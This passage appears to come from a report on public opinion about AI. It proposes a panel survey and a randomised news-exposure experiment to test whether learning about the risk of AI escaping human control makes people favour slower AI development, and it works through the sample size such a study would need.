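A panel survey could follow people as they learn of the risk. Researchers would first ask an open question about extinction, then ask what respondents had heard about AI escaping human control, and only then ask about their fears, their trust and how fast they wanted AI to be developed. They would repeat the survey with the same people some months later. If awareness matters, people who learned of the risk between the two surveys should move towards favouring slower development more than people who did not, even among those whose views on jobs and privacy changed by the same amount.

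Such a panel would have to be large. The Annenberg panel measured changes in expectations about AI's impact to within about 3.7 points. If a tenth of its 1,241 members learned of the risk between interviews, the margin of error on the difference between them and everyone else would be about

3.7 × √(1,241/124 + 1,241/1,117) ≈ 12 points

Researchers would need roughly 7,500 people to reduce the margin to 5 points. They would also need a comparison group that had not answered the extinction questions in the first round, because asking people about a danger can make them aware of it.

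Even in a large panel, people who come across a warning differ from people who don't. Researchers could address this problem by randomly assigning members to read or watch a news report about either loss of control or job losses, then interviewing everyone again after a month. That would show whether the effect lasts and whether a warning about control changes policy views more than one about jobs.
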